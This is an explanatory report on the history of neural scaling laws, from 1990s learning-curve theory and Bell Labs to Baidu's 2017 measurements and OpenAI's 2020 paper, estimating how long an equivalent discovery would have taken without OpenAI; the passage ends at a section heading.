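# Empirical scaling research before 2020, and how soon scaling laws would have been found without OpenAI

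## What a scaling law is, and what OpenAI reported in January 2020

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a machine-learning model's error from its size, the quantity of its training data, or the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers train many models of different sizes, measure each one's error and fit a curve to the results. If the curve holds beyond the largest model they trained, they can estimate how well a much more expensive model will perform before paying for it. Developers and investors now base large spending decisions partly on such estimates, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the curves are empirical regularities and may fail at untested scales.

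The best-known formulas come from a paper by the AI laboratory OpenAI, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which OpenAI's website dates to January 23, 2020. The paper reported that a language model's error falls along smooth, simple curves as its size, data and computing budget grow, and that anyone with a bigger budget should spend most of it on a bigger model. Some of this was already in print. A group at the Chinese company Baidu had measured similar curves in 2017, and Rosenfeld and colleagues had published a formula covering model size and data together in September 2019. This report calls the time between January 2020 and the date when an equivalent result would have become public without OpenAI's publication the counterfactual delay. Estimating it requires first specifying which result is meant, because there were several.

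### Data, parameters, compute and loss

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, given the text so far. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. The model's parameters are adjustable numbers that start out random, and the model's size is the number of parameters it has. Training runs batches of text through the model and, after each batch, adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next tokens more probable. Each round of adjustments is called a training step.

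The usual error measure is cross-entropy loss, the average surprise at the true next token. If the model gave that token a probability of *p*, the surprise is −ln *p*, in units called nats. A probability of one half gives a surprise of 0.7 nats, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.3. The loss that matters is the loss on text outside the training data, called the generalization error. A learning curve plots that error against the number of training examples. A language model's loss cannot reach zero, because human writing is not fully predictable. The loss that would remain with unlimited data and an unlimited model is called the irreducible error.

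Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. The models in question need about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to change the parameters. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues measure compute in petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for one day, so the example takes about 1.4 petaflop-days.

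A power law is a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. It can be written as *y* = *a* · *x*^(−α), where α is the exponent. Taking logarithms gives log *y* = log *a* − α log *x*, so a power law appears as a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, and a larger exponent means a steeper fall. People argue about the exponent because it determines how much improvement the next tenfold increase in *x* will bring.

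### The experiments and the three single-variable laws

OpenAI trained its models on WebText2, a scrape of web pages linked in Reddit posts that had received at least a few upvotes. It held 20.3 million documents and about 23 billion tokens. The models were transformers, the neural-network design behind nearly all large language models since, mostly with a context of 1,024 tokens. The smallest had 768 parameters and the largest had 1.5 billion, roughly the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's flagship model from 2019. Datasets ranged from 22 million tokens to the full 23 billion. Most runs lasted 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each.

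In Kaplan and colleagues' formulas, *N* is the number of parameters excluding the embedding table, which sits at the start of a transformer and turns each token of the vocabulary into a list of numbers. In a small model, this table can hold a large share of all parameters. Loss seemed to depend on the number of layers as well as on size when they counted the table, but models of different depths fell on a single line once they left it out.

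With *D* for the number of tokens in the dataset and *C* for compute, the three laws are:

$$L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = (D_c/D)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = (C_c/C)^{0.050}$$

The law for parameters applies to models trained on ample data until they nearly stop improving. The law for data applies to large models trained on a limited dataset until the loss on unseen text stops falling. The law for compute assumes the best model size for each budget and a correction for batch size. Without that correction, the measured exponent was 0.057.

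With an exponent of 0.076, ten times the parameters multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), about 0.84. The factor is the same from one million to ten million parameters as from 100 million to a billion. With the published constant *N*<sub>c</sub> = 8.8 × 10¹³, a model of 100 million parameters should have a loss of 2.83 nats, equivalent to a choice among 17 equally likely tokens. A model of one billion should have a loss of 2.38 nats, equivalent to a choice among 11. But halving the loss by size alone would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. Ten times the data multiplies the loss by 0.80, and ten times the compute multiplies it by 0.89.

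The evidence behind the three numbers is uneven. By Kaplan and colleagues' own account, the parameter law spans six orders of magnitude and the compute law eight, but the data law only a little over two. They say that the constants depend on the vocabulary and have no fundamental meaning. The exponents seem more robust, because the same models' loss on books, Wikipedia and other web text fell with nearly the same power of *N*, though all of those models had trained on WebText2. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), a review, still warns against treating such exponents as universal. None of the three formulas includes an irreducible error, so each implies that loss eventually falls to zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew this was impossible, but they had not yet seen the trend flatten.

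### One formula for size and data

A laboratory that enlarges its model usually has to enlarge its dataset too, and the separate laws do not say by how much. For that one needs a joint formula, one equation that gives loss as a function of both:

$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

The equation reduces to the law for parameters as the data grows without limit, because the second term vanishes, and to the law for data as the model grows without limit. Kaplan and colleagues designed it to have these limits, and so that a change of vocabulary would only rescale the loss. Their remaining design principle, that the formula should expand in whole powers of 1/*D* when data is plentiful, explains why *N* and *D* enter it differently. They admitted that this principle had much weaker support than the others, and said the best argument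 for the equation was that it fitted their results.

The formula fit the results with α<sub>N</sub> = 0.076 and α<sub>D</sub> = 0.103 (slightly above the 0.095 of the separate data law), except on the smallest dataset, about 20 million tokens, where one pass through the data took only 40 training steps. The formula also gave a rule for overfitting, which is when a model keeps improving on its training text but stops improving on other text. The penalty from overfitting depends on the ratio *N*^0.74/*D*, so a model eight times larger needs only about five times the data to avoid it. For models of up to a billion parameters, 22 billion tokens were enough.

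Researchers later moved to a simpler equation that adds a term for model size to a term for data, with no interaction between them, though the interaction may have been worth keeping. In *Skaling* (2026), Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues tested the additive form on two large grids of training runs and found that its errors were larger for models with far too much or far too little data for their size. Restoring the interaction with an outer exponent like the one in OpenAI's equation cut the prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

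### Where the next unit of compute should go

Suppose the compute budget is fixed. A laboratory can train a small model for a long time or a large one briefly, and the split that gives the lowest loss is the compute-optimal allocation. To find it, Kaplan and colleagues fitted the loss as a function of size and the number of training steps *S*, with data plentiful:

$$L(N,S) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.077} + \left(\frac{S_c}{S}\right)^{0.76}$$

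The exponent for training steps is about ten times the exponent for parameters. Doubling the parameters shrinks the size term by about 5%, while doubling the steps shrinks the step term by about 41%. The step term therefore soon becomes small, and further steps reduce the loss very little. Compute is proportional to parameters × batch size × steps, so for a fixed amount of compute, adding parameters means training for less time. Minimizing the loss over *N* under that constraint puts the optimum where the step term is about a tenth of the size term. Training should therefore stop while the loss is still about 10% above the value it would reach with unlimited training. Most researchers trained for much longer. The team calculated that, compared with training to within 2% of that value, stopping at the optimum reaches the same loss with 2.7 times the parameters and 65% less compute.

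As models grow, they need almost no additional steps to stay at this point, but they can use larger batches. McCandlish, Kaplan and others at OpenAI had shown in 2018 that batches can grow up to a critical size before they start to waste compute, and for language models this critical size rises as the loss falls. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reports measurements in which the best model size grows as *C*^0.73, the batch size as *C*^0.24 and the number of steps as *C*^0.03. Ten times the compute thus calls for a model more than five times as large but only about twice the data, and the paper suggests that "big models may be more important than big data."

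The data exponent of 0.095 describes a large model that trains repeatedly on a limited dataset until it overfits, whereas the allocation rule comes from runs in which data is not the constraint. That is why the rule can favor model size even though the exponent for data is larger than the one for parameters, an apparent mismatch that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Later work overturned the rule, putting the optimal exponent for model size near 0.5. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traced most of the gap to OpenAI's use of small models and its omission of embeddings from the parameter count.

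The 2020 paper also described a conflict between its scaling laws. Avoiding overfitting requires data to grow with compute as *C*^0.54, but under the paper's allocation rule, data grows with only about half that exponent. At large enough scale, the compute law therefore predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this happens at roughly 10,000 petaflop-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and concluded that the laws must break down there or earlier. They also suggested that the loss at that point, 1.7 nats per token, might be a rough estimate of the irreducible error of natural language.

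### Shape

Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer's architecture had little effect on its loss if the parameter count stayed fixed. They varied the depth, the width, the number of attention heads (the units with which a transformer relates tokens to one another) and the size of the feed-forward layers, and the loss changed by a few percent. A wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. The schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, also mattered little, provided that it began with a warm-up and ended near zero.

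This claim is about transformers of different proportions, and it only partly applies to other architectures. The team also trained LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language modelling before transformers. The LSTMs matched transformers of equal size on tokens early in the context but did worse on later ones. "Weak dependence on architecture" is a fair summary as long as readers keep that difference in mind.

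### How far to trust the decimals

Such fits are now routine, and often unreliable. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, covered 51 papers on scaling. Of these, 45 quantified a trend with a power law, only 19 supplied analysis code, and most reported no meaningful check of the law they had fitted. OpenAI's 2020 paper, one of the 51, does not describe its fitting procedure. When Li and colleagues tried OpenAI's joint formula on other data, they kept getting the absurd answer that the optimal number of data points was one. They also present OpenAI's overfitting rule, *D* ∝ *N*^0.74, as its allocation rule, but the allocation exponents imply something closer to *D* ∝ *N*^0.37.

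Scaling-law fits would remain uncertain even with better documentation. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, refitted four published sets of training runs by the standard method and then searched for other curves that matched the data at least as well. When the curves were extrapolated to 300 times the largest compute in the data, their estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. A rival discovery should therefore count as equivalent if it has the same form and practical use, even if it does not reproduce OpenAI's exponents of 0.076 or 0.73.

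That form can be hard to see in small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, looked for scaling laws in models of 4 to 34 million parameters, the smallest of which train in under an hour on one graphics processor. With 4 different training settings per model size, no law was visible. With 64 it was clear but imprecise, and only with 256 was it accurate. Larger models were much less sensitive to their settings. A university group could have afforded these experiments by 2019, but if it tuned its small models casually, it could have seen only noise. OpenAI had models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, which made the trend easier to identify.

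### What Kaplan and colleagues credited to others

The related-work section of the 2020 paper cites two 2001 studies for power laws between performance and dataset size, one by Michele Banko and Eric Brill and one by Joshua Goodman. It calls the Baidu group's work of 2017 and 2019 "perhaps the closest to ours in the literature", but notes that Baidu had found that data must grow faster than model size, while OpenAI found that it can grow more slowly. Kaplan and colleagues saw "some parallels" between their work on allocating compute and a 2019 paper by Aran Komatsuzaki, which also contained power laws in training time. They observed that EfficientNet, a family of image-recognition models from 2019, seemed to follow an approximate power law between accuracy and size. EfficientNet's designers had prescribed particular proportions of depth and width, but the OpenAI team thought the exact proportions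 were unimportant compared with overall scale.

OpenAI's paper mentions Rosenfeld and colleagues in one sentence, as "very recent work" with a similar formula, and a footnote says that their paper appeared after OpenAI's work was complete. If the footnote is right, OpenAI had its main results by about September 2019 and did not publish them for about four months. The footnote is also OpenAI's acknowledgement that another group had independently reached a comparable joint formula. None of these comparisons puts the groups' exponents side by side, so someone who read only this paper could not tell how much of the result was new.

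### Five findings with five possible dates

The paper's main claims separate into five components, and they would not have been equally hard for someone else to find.

| Component | OpenAI's finding | What another group would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Data law | Loss falls as *D*^(−0.095) | One large model, trained on subsets of a single corpus |
| Model-size law | Loss falls as *N*^(−0.076) | Many model sizes and a corpus too big for them to overfit |
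| Joint formula | One equation for *N* and *D* | A grid that crosses model sizes with dataset sizes |
| Compute law with its allocation rule | Loss falls as *C*^(−0.050); best size grows as *C*^0.73 | The course of training for many sizes, or a joint formula and some algebra |
| Weak dependence on architecture | A few percent at fixed *N* | Models of equal size and different proportions |

A single date for "scaling laws" would hide these differences. OpenAI itself cites precursors to the data law going back to 2001, so the delay could be zero for the claim that loss falls as a power of the amount of data. For the model-size law, Kaplan and colleagues thought it crucial to leave embeddings out of the parameter count, but Lourie and colleagues got a reasonable law from each of six ways of counting parameters. This suggests that researchers would have seen the trend even if they hadn't happened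 to leave embeddings out.

Some of the components can also be derived from others. A joint formula for loss in terms of model size *N* and data *D* contains the model-size law and the data law as its two limits. The compute law takes only a few more lines of calculus. Suppose loss is an irreducible part plus a term falling as *N*^(−a) and a term falling as *D*^(−b), and training passes once over the data, so that compute is proportional to *N* × *D*. Minimizing the loss at fixed compute then gives a reducible loss that falls as a power of compute, with exponent *ab*/(*a* + *b*). OpenAI used a longer derivation involving training steps and critical batch sizes, which another group would not have needed. The delay in finding the compute law may therefore have depended less on who could afford the experiments than on who thought to ask how to split a compute budget between model size and data.

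OpenAI's allocation rule, *C*^0.73, was wrong. Another group, working later with larger models, might have published the better rule straight away, and *C*^0.73 would never have appeared. If only an exact replica counted as equivalent, the delay would then be infinite. The sensible test is whether somebody would have published a formula for dividing a compute budget between model and data, even if its numbers differed from OpenAI's.

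## Theory and small-scale measurement of learning curves, 1990 to mid-2017

The data law is the oldest of the five components. Theorists had derived power-law learning curves by 1992, and engineers at AT&T Bell Laboratories were using such curves to plan neural-network training in 1993, although OpenAI's paper traces the law only to 2001. By mid-2017 researchers had measured the benefit of more data on a billion words and on 300 million images. But nobody could have used this work to predict the loss of a large language model, because the theory gave the wrong exponents and most of the measurements varied only the amount of data.

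### Why error should fall as a power of the data

Theorists approached learning curves in two ways. One was to prove an upper bound on a model's generalization error after training on *m* examples. In the late 1980s they derived such bounds from the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. These bounds fall as a power of *m*. But Hestness, Narang and colleagues point out in their 2017 Baidu study, *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, that the bounds rest on strict assumptions, for instance that some model in the family fits the data correctly, or that the examples far outnumber the model's capacity. For real applications the bounds are usually loose, and sometimes they guarantee only that the error rate will not exceed 100%, which is no help in planning a training run.

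The other approach was to calculate the average error. Shun-ichi Amari and colleagues did this in 1992, as did Sebastian Seung, Haim Sompolinsky and Naftali Tishby. They used methods from statistical mechanics, which derives the behavior of a gas by averaging over the possible arrangements of its molecules. A setting of the network's weights takes the place of an arrangement, and the network's error on the training examples takes the place of the arrangement's energy. Averaging over the settings and over random training sets gives the error of a typical trained network. In Amari's results, that error falls as *m*^β, with β equal to −0.5, −1 or −2 depending on the problem.

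A toy problem reproduces the two faster exponents. A learner has to find a cut-off on a line from random examples, each correctly labelled as left or right of it. The cut-off must lie in the gap between the nearest examples on either side. With *m* examples that gap is about 1/*m* wide, so any guess inside it misclassifies at most about 1/*m* of new examples, and the exponent is −1. If no example ever falls within a certain interval around the cut-off, any guess in that interval makes no errors. A learner that picks at random among the guesses consistent with its examples lands outside the interval with a probability of about 1/*m*, and when it does, its error is about 1/*m*. The average error is the product, about 1/*m*², and the exponent is −2.

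*Four Types of Learning Curves* (1992), by Amari, Naotake Fujita and Shigeru Shinomoto, showed how the exponent of a learning curve depends on the learning conditions. With noise-free labels, the exponent was −1 if a single setting of the parameters was correct and −2 if a range of settings was. With noisy labels, a learner that gives definite answers improved more slowly, with an exponent of −0.5.

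Learning curves need not follow a power law. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) cite a proof that for any learning method there are data distributions on which the error approaches its minimum arbitrarily slowly. Other calculations from statistical mechanics produced curves with sudden drops, or power laws with exponents other than ½ or 1. To forecast a real network's learning curve, researchers had to know which set of assumptions the network satisfied, and they could not determine that from the theory.

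### The coin that gives −0.5

Hestness and colleagues derive the exponent of −0.5 in an appendix, for about the simplest noisy problem there is. A learner watches *i* tosses of a fair coin and estimates the probability of heads as the fraction of heads so far. If *k* tosses came up heads, the estimate misses the true value by |*k*/*i* − ½|. There are 2^*i* equally likely sequences of tosses, and the number with exactly *k* heads is the binomial coefficient "*i* choose *k*". The expected error is therefore

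$$E_i = \frac{1}{2^i}\sum_{k=0}^{i}\binom{i}{k}\left|\frac{k}{i}-\frac{1}{2}\right|$$

The sum is symmetric, since too many heads is as likely as too few, so it is enough to add up the cases with too few heads and double the result. Almost all the terms then cancel. For an even number of tosses, what remains is

$$E_i = \frac{1}{2^{i+1}}\binom{i}{i/2} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi i}}$$

where the last step uses Stirling's approximation for factorials. After 100 tosses the expected error is 0.040, and after 10,000 it is 0.0040. A hundred times the data gives a tenth of the error, which is what an exponent of −0.5 means. The reason is that chance deviations partly cancel. The typical surplus of heads grows only as the square root of the number of tosses, and dividing it by the number of tosses leaves 1/√*i*.

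Hestness and colleagues say that the proof extends to biased coins and to several other error measures, but the choice of measure can change the exponent. *Scaling Laws* (2025), a Stanford CS336 lecture on language models, gives a similar example in which a learner estimates the mean of a bell curve with variance σ² from *n* draws. The expected squared error is σ²/*n*. Its exponent is −1 because squaring an error doubles the exponent.

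Cross-entropy loss behaves like a squared error in the coin problem. If the estimated probability is off by a small amount δ, the loss exceeds its minimum by about 2δ² nats. Classical theory would therefore predict an exponent closer to −1 than to −0.5 for a language model's reducible loss, which makes the small exponents of real language models even more surprising.

### Bell Labs, 1993

In the early 1990s Bell Labs was developing neural networks to read handwritten characters. According to *Bell Labs and the neural network, 1986–1996*, a history of that work, the applications AT&T promoted as successes depended on US Postal Service workers to correct the system's errors. Lower error rates were valuable, but testing new designs was slow. Training one on the full database of 60,000 digits took three weeks, and there were far more designs than anyone could try.

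Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993) explained in *Learning Curves* why training every design on a small sample and keeping the best could select the wrong one. Learning curves can cross, so the best design at 10,000 examples might be worse than another once the database passed 15,000. They wanted to predict each design's error on the full database from a few small training runs, and to spend the three weeks of full training only on promising designs.

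Their method tracks a network's error on its own training examples as well as its test error. With few examples a network can fit almost all of them, so the training error starts low and rises as the sample grows, while the test error starts high and falls. The two approach a common value *a*:

$$E_{\text{test}} = a + \frac{b}{m^{\alpha}} \qquad E_{\text{train}} = a - \frac{b}{m^{\alpha}}$$

The theoretical support came from Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby. Their calculations covered tasks that no setting of the network's weights can solve perfectly, and they assumed that the network has a large number of weights. Under those conditions both errors approach the common value symmetrically, with α between ½ and 1. Adding the two equations gives 2*a*, and subtracting them gives 2*b*/*m*^α. The procedure follows directly:

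1. Train the network on samples of several intermediate sizes and measure both errors each time.
2. Plot the logarithm of their sum, and the logarithm of their difference, against the logarithm of the sample size.
3. Fit a straight line to each. The sum should give a flat line, which yields *a*. The difference should give a falling line, whose slope is −α and whose height yields *b*.
4. Put the three numbers into the formula for test error and calculate its value for the full database.

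Subtracting one error from the other removes their shared floor, *a*, which solves a problem that people who fit scaling laws still face. A curve that flattens toward an unknown floor looks much like a shallower curve with no floor, so the floor and the exponent are hard to estimate together. The method also works if the two errors approach *a* with different amplitudes, because their difference is still a straight line on the plot and a suitably weighted sum is still constant.

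Cortes and colleagues first tried this on simple linear classifiers that had to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Runs on up to 2,560 examples predicted the rest of the curve very well. A small fully connected network, averaged over 20 training sets of each size, also produced the expected straight lines. They then applied the method to a real decision involving LeNet, the laboratory's well-known digit recognizer. They had modified it by adding feature maps, which are groups of units that each search the whole image for one pattern. After both networks had trained on 12,000 digits, it was clear that the new one would perform better, but not by how much. From three sample sizes, the team predicted that its error at 60,000 digits would be less than half of LeNet's. The result of the full training run agreed well with this prediction.

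That was a real forecast of a neural network's performance, but it extrapolated fivefold at most, and the team reports only one such test at full scale. They also found that the exponent was smaller for harder tasks, which have a higher floor *a*. No theory of the time explained this, and the team suspected that the limited number of inputs to their classifiers (256) was responsible. In hindsight, it was an early sign that the exponent depends on the problem and has to be measured.

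Their floor differs from the irreducible error in a modern scaling law because it is specific to one network and includes error from whatever that network is too small or too badly designed to learn. The team was also interested in the part of the floor that comes from the data alone. A year later, Cortes and Jackel applied for a patent, *Method and apparatus for determining the limit on learning machine accuracy*, which addresses the limit that data quality imposes.

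### Did Bell Labs discover scaling laws?

Some people now credit Bell Labs with finding scaling laws decades before OpenAI. A slide in the Stanford CS336 lecture is headed "Earliest (data) scaling law paper – 1993". Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs had a scaling law only for data. It included an irreducible term, and they fitted it to multilayer networks and used it to decide how to allocate computing time. Laboratories use scaling laws for a similar purpose today. The word "earliest" is more doubtful, since Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby had published the form of the curve a year before, and the Bell Labs paper cites them for it. Bell Labs added a procedure that worked on real data.

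The other four components are missing. The modified LeNet was larger than the original, but the team gave each network its own curve and drew no line from one to the other, so there is no model-size law and no joint formula. Computing time appears only as a cost to avoid. And on architecture their evidence points away from OpenAI's finding, because the whole method exists to catch cases where one design overtakes another. (The two results do not contradict each other, since OpenAI's finding covers only transformers of equal size.)

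The Bell Labs team also had a narrower aim than OpenAI. They wanted to know which network to train on their database of 60,000 digits, while OpenAI wanted to know what a laboratory would gain from training runs far larger than any it had yet done. One can use the same curve to answer both questions, but in 1993 there was no prospect of a thousandfold larger training run, so the second did not seem worth asking.

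### A billion words and 300 million images

Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft came closer to that second question in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001). The task was to choose between easily confused words, such as "principal" and "principle", from the surrounding text. Well-edited text already contains the right answers, so they could train on subsets of a billion-word corpus without labelling it by hand. The corpus was about a thousand times larger than those used in earlier work on the problem. They compared four fairly simple methods: a perceptron, a related method called Winnow, naive Bayes, and a memory-based learner that compares new cases with stored ones. Accuracy was still rising at a billion words, and the ranking of the methods changed as the training data grew. Banko and Brill suggested that researchers reconsider how much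 they spent on better algorithms and how much on more text.

Later accounts differ on whether Banko and Brill found a power law. Kaplan and colleagues cite the study as a precedent for one. Hestness and colleagues write only that the results "appear to show" power-law scaling, and the Stanford lecture calls the trend log-linear. Banko and Brill also reported that the model size needed to fit the data grew "log-linearly", but Hestness and colleagues estimate from the same results that for two of the methods it grew as roughly the 0.72 power of the data. Ten times the text would then need a model about five times as large. These methods add stored cases or weights as new words and contexts appear in the data, so the data determined the size of the model. The experiment therefore could not show how a larger model would perform on the same text, and the estimate is not a rule for choosing model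 size.

The Stanford lecture credits Kolachina and colleagues (2012) with early tests of different formulas for learning curves and with finding a power law between the amount of data and performance on a practical task. In 2016 Baidu's Deep Speech 2 team trained a speech recognition network of 68 million parameters on datasets of different sizes, and its word error rate fell roughly as a power of the amount of data.

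The largest experiment of the period came from Google. In July 2017 Chen Sun, Abhinav Shrivastava, Saurabh Singh and Abhinav Gupta published *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*. They trained image-recognition networks, mainly a 101-layer ResNet, on up to 300 million automatically labelled images, when the standard dataset had little more than a million. They measured how well the networks did on established tasks such as finding objects in photographs. Performance was still improving at 300 million images, and deeper networks gained more from the extra data than shallower ones. Sun and colleagues concluded that performance grows logarithmically with the amount of data, a conclusion that Hestness and colleagues call curious.

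Each tenfold increase in data adds the same number of percentage points of accuracy under a logarithmic law, whereas under a power law it removes the same fraction of the remaining error. A logarithmic law cannot hold forever, because accuracy would eventually exceed 100%, but the two laws can be almost indistinguishable over a limited range. For example, if error follows a power law with an exponent of 0.1 and the data grows thirtyfold, from 10 million images to 300 million, a plot of error against the logarithm of the data differs from a straight line between its endpoints by only about 1% of the starting error. With an exponent of 0.3, the gap is about 8%, which is easier to see, but only if one plots error and compares the two curves.

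In mid-2017, one of the best-equipped laboratories in the world had varied both data and depth at very large scale without publishing a power law or a joint formula. This is evidence against estimating the delay without OpenAI on the assumption that anyone with enough data and hardware would automatically have written down the scaling laws. But it is only one case, and Sun and colleagues were trying to find out whether more data still helped, which a rough trend was enough to show.

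### The right form with the wrong exponents

Of the five components, this work established only the general form of the data law, in which error falls as a power of the number of examples, possibly toward a floor. It offered no precedent for the model-size law or for the compute law and its allocation rule. Deeper networks showed larger gains in the Google study, which hinted at the interaction that a joint formula describes, but this result was not enough to determine how large a model to train.

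Even the data law was of little use for forecasting without the right exponent. Hestness and colleagues later measured exponents between −0.07 and −0.35 in real applications. The table compares these with the theoretical values, ignoring any floor.

| Exponent | Origin | Data needed to halve the error | Error left after 100 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Theory, no noise, many correct settings | 1.4 times | 0.01% |
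| −1 | Theory, no noise, one correct setting | 2 times | 1% |
| −0.5 | Theory, noisy labels; coin estimate | 4 times | 10% |
| −0.35 | Steepest in Baidu's range | 7 times | 20% |
| −0.07 | Shallowest in Baidu's range | 20,000 times | 72% |

A team that expected error to fall with the inverse square root of dataset size would predict that a hundredfold larger dataset would cut its error by 90%. With the smallest exponents Baidu measured, which were for language models, the error would fall by 28%. The team might well conclude that its model was broken or had reached its lowest possible error, when the error was still falling steadily as a power law.

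The derivations were correct, but their assumptions do not describe deep learning. The coin has a single unknown number, and every toss helps estimate it. A network that can represent almost any function has to learn what happens in many different regions of its input, and an example from one region may reveal little about another. The Stanford CS336 lecture illustrates this with *n* noisy measurements of an unknown function on a square. Dividing the square into √*n* boxes puts about √*n* measurements in each. Averaging within a box leaves a squared error of about 1/√*n*, compared with 1/*n* when estimating a single mean from all the data. The lecture gives a rough exponent of −1/*d* for *d* input dimensions, since more dimensions mean more regions to cover. The exact value depends on how smooth the function is.

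By that rough rule, an exponent of −0.07 would correspond to data with about 14 effective dimensions. Statisticians knew well before 2017 that learning slows as the number of dimensions grows, so very small exponents need not have surprised them. But nobody could say in advance how many effective dimensions English text has, and according to the lecture, methods for estimating such numbers are still unreliable. In practice, researchers measure the exponent first and infer the dimension from it.

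Explanations of the other laws came later still. At the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore of MIT presented an explanation for the effect of model size, summarized in The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*. A language model represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the representations overlap, and the error from this overlap should halve when the model's width doubles. That corresponds to an exponent of 1 for width, and the MIT group measured 0.91. Their work came more than five years after OpenAI published its model-size law. Without OpenAI, an equivalent law would very probably have come from people who trained many models and plotted the results, rather than from a theorist who derived it before anyone had measured it.

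## Baidu's experiments of 2017 and its projections of 2019

Theory could not supply the exponents, so they had to be measured. In December 2017, Hestness and colleagues at Baidu published many learning curves for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and found a power law in all four. Villalobos (2023), in *Scaling laws literature review*, a survey for the research group Epoch AI, writes that the modern study of scaling laws arguably started with this work. In February 2019, three of the same researchers used the curves to estimate what it would take to reach much lower error. They estimated that language would require a model with 23.8 billion parameters, about 16 times the size of the largest one OpenAI trained for its 2020 paper.

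### Cutting a dataset into shards

Bell Labs had extrapolated the curve of one fixed network at a time. Engineers usually build a bigger network once they have more data, and the Baidu team wanted a curve that described this practice. They therefore had to find the right network for each dataset size before they could plot a single point. The procedure was as follows:

1. Choose a network design with state-of-the-art results on a large dataset, and reproduce those results.
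2. Shuffle the dataset, so that any part of it resembles the whole, and cut it into shards: 0.1% of the data, then 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, in steps of about two, until the largest shard is 100 to 1,000 times the smallest. Keep a separate validation set that overlaps none of the shards, and score every model on it.
3. Switch off regularization, meaning techniques such as weight decay that discourage a network from memorizing its training examples. These techniques can reduce a network's effective capacity, and the team wanted to see how much capacity each shard called for.
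4. On the smallest shard, train many versions of the network with different numbers of layers and units, and keep the one with the lowest validation loss. Find the best version for the largest shard too.
5. Work upward through the shards in between. Guess the best size for the next shard from the size that won on the last one, and train a range of candidates around the guess. In most cases, search over batch sizes and learning rates as well.
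6. Plot the lowest error on each shard against the shard's size, on logarithmic axes, and fit a straight line. Then do the same for the size of the winning network.

With *D* for the amount of training data and *N* for the number of parameters, the two lines correspond to two formulas:

$$\text{error}(D) = a\,D^{\beta} \qquad N_{\text{best}}(D) = s\,D^{\gamma}$$

Each point is the best result of a search, so the experiment needed a lot of compute, roughly 50 years of GPU time. The longest training runs lasted six weeks. The largest models often did not fit in a GPU's memory, which limited how far the team could extend each curve.

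### The measured exponents

The translation experiments show why it matters whether the network grows with the data. The team trained a recurrent German-to-English system on up to 4.5 million sentence pairs, first at two fixed sizes of 17 million and 48 million parameters. Each network's error fell toward its own floor. The error above that floor shrank as a power of dataset size, with an exponent of −0.360 for the smaller network and −0.300 for the larger. The curve through the best network at each dataset size was much shallower, with an exponent of about −0.128. This curve switches to a larger network before the smaller one's error levels off. Someone planning to keep enlarging the network would need this curve to forecast its error.

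| Task and error measure | Networks | Exponent | Error left after ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, wrong tokens | LSTM with attention | −0.128 | 74% |
| Word language models, cross-entropy | LSTM, recurrent highway network | −0.066 | 86% |
| Character language models, cross-entropy | Recurrent highway network | −0.094 | 81% |
| Images, wrong first guess (top-1) | ResNet | −0.309 | 49% |
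| Speech, wrong characters | Deep Speech 2, attention model | −0.30 | 50% |

The rows are only loosely comparable, because the exponent depends on the error measure. When the team scored the same image networks on whether the right answer was among their top five predictions, the exponent was −0.488, close to the −0.5 of classical theory and well outside Baidu's headline range of −0.07 to −0.35.

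For language models, Baidu measured data exponents of 0.066 with words and 0.094 with characters. OpenAI measured 0.095 in 2020, writing the exponent without the minus sign. OpenAI's tokens are longer than characters and often shorter than words, so there is no reason to expect an exact match. Both groups found that a language model's loss falls as a small power of its training data, and neither included a minimum loss in its formula. Baidu had therefore published the data law for neural language models two years before OpenAI's paper.

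The team described a full learning curve as having three regions. In the small-data region, a model does no better than guessing. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, guessing gives a cross-entropy of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, and the networks stayed near that level until they had about 25 images per category. In the power-law region, error falls predictably as examples are added. In the irreducible-error region, noise in the data and mislabelled examples prevent further improvement. The team reached this last region only on toy problems. None of the curves for real tasks had begun to flatten for this reason, though some bent upward on the largest subsets of the data because big models were hard to train.

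The team's handling of those bends deserves some suspicion. When the word models drifted above the line at 10% of the dataset, and the character models at 2%, the team searched harder for good training settings. Larger batches and higher learning rates usually closed much of the gap. The extra searching is defensible, because each point is supposed to be the lowest loss achievable on that shard, and a better search can only lower it. But searching hardest where the points miss the line tends to produce a straighter line than the team would otherwise have found.

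### Different networks, same slope

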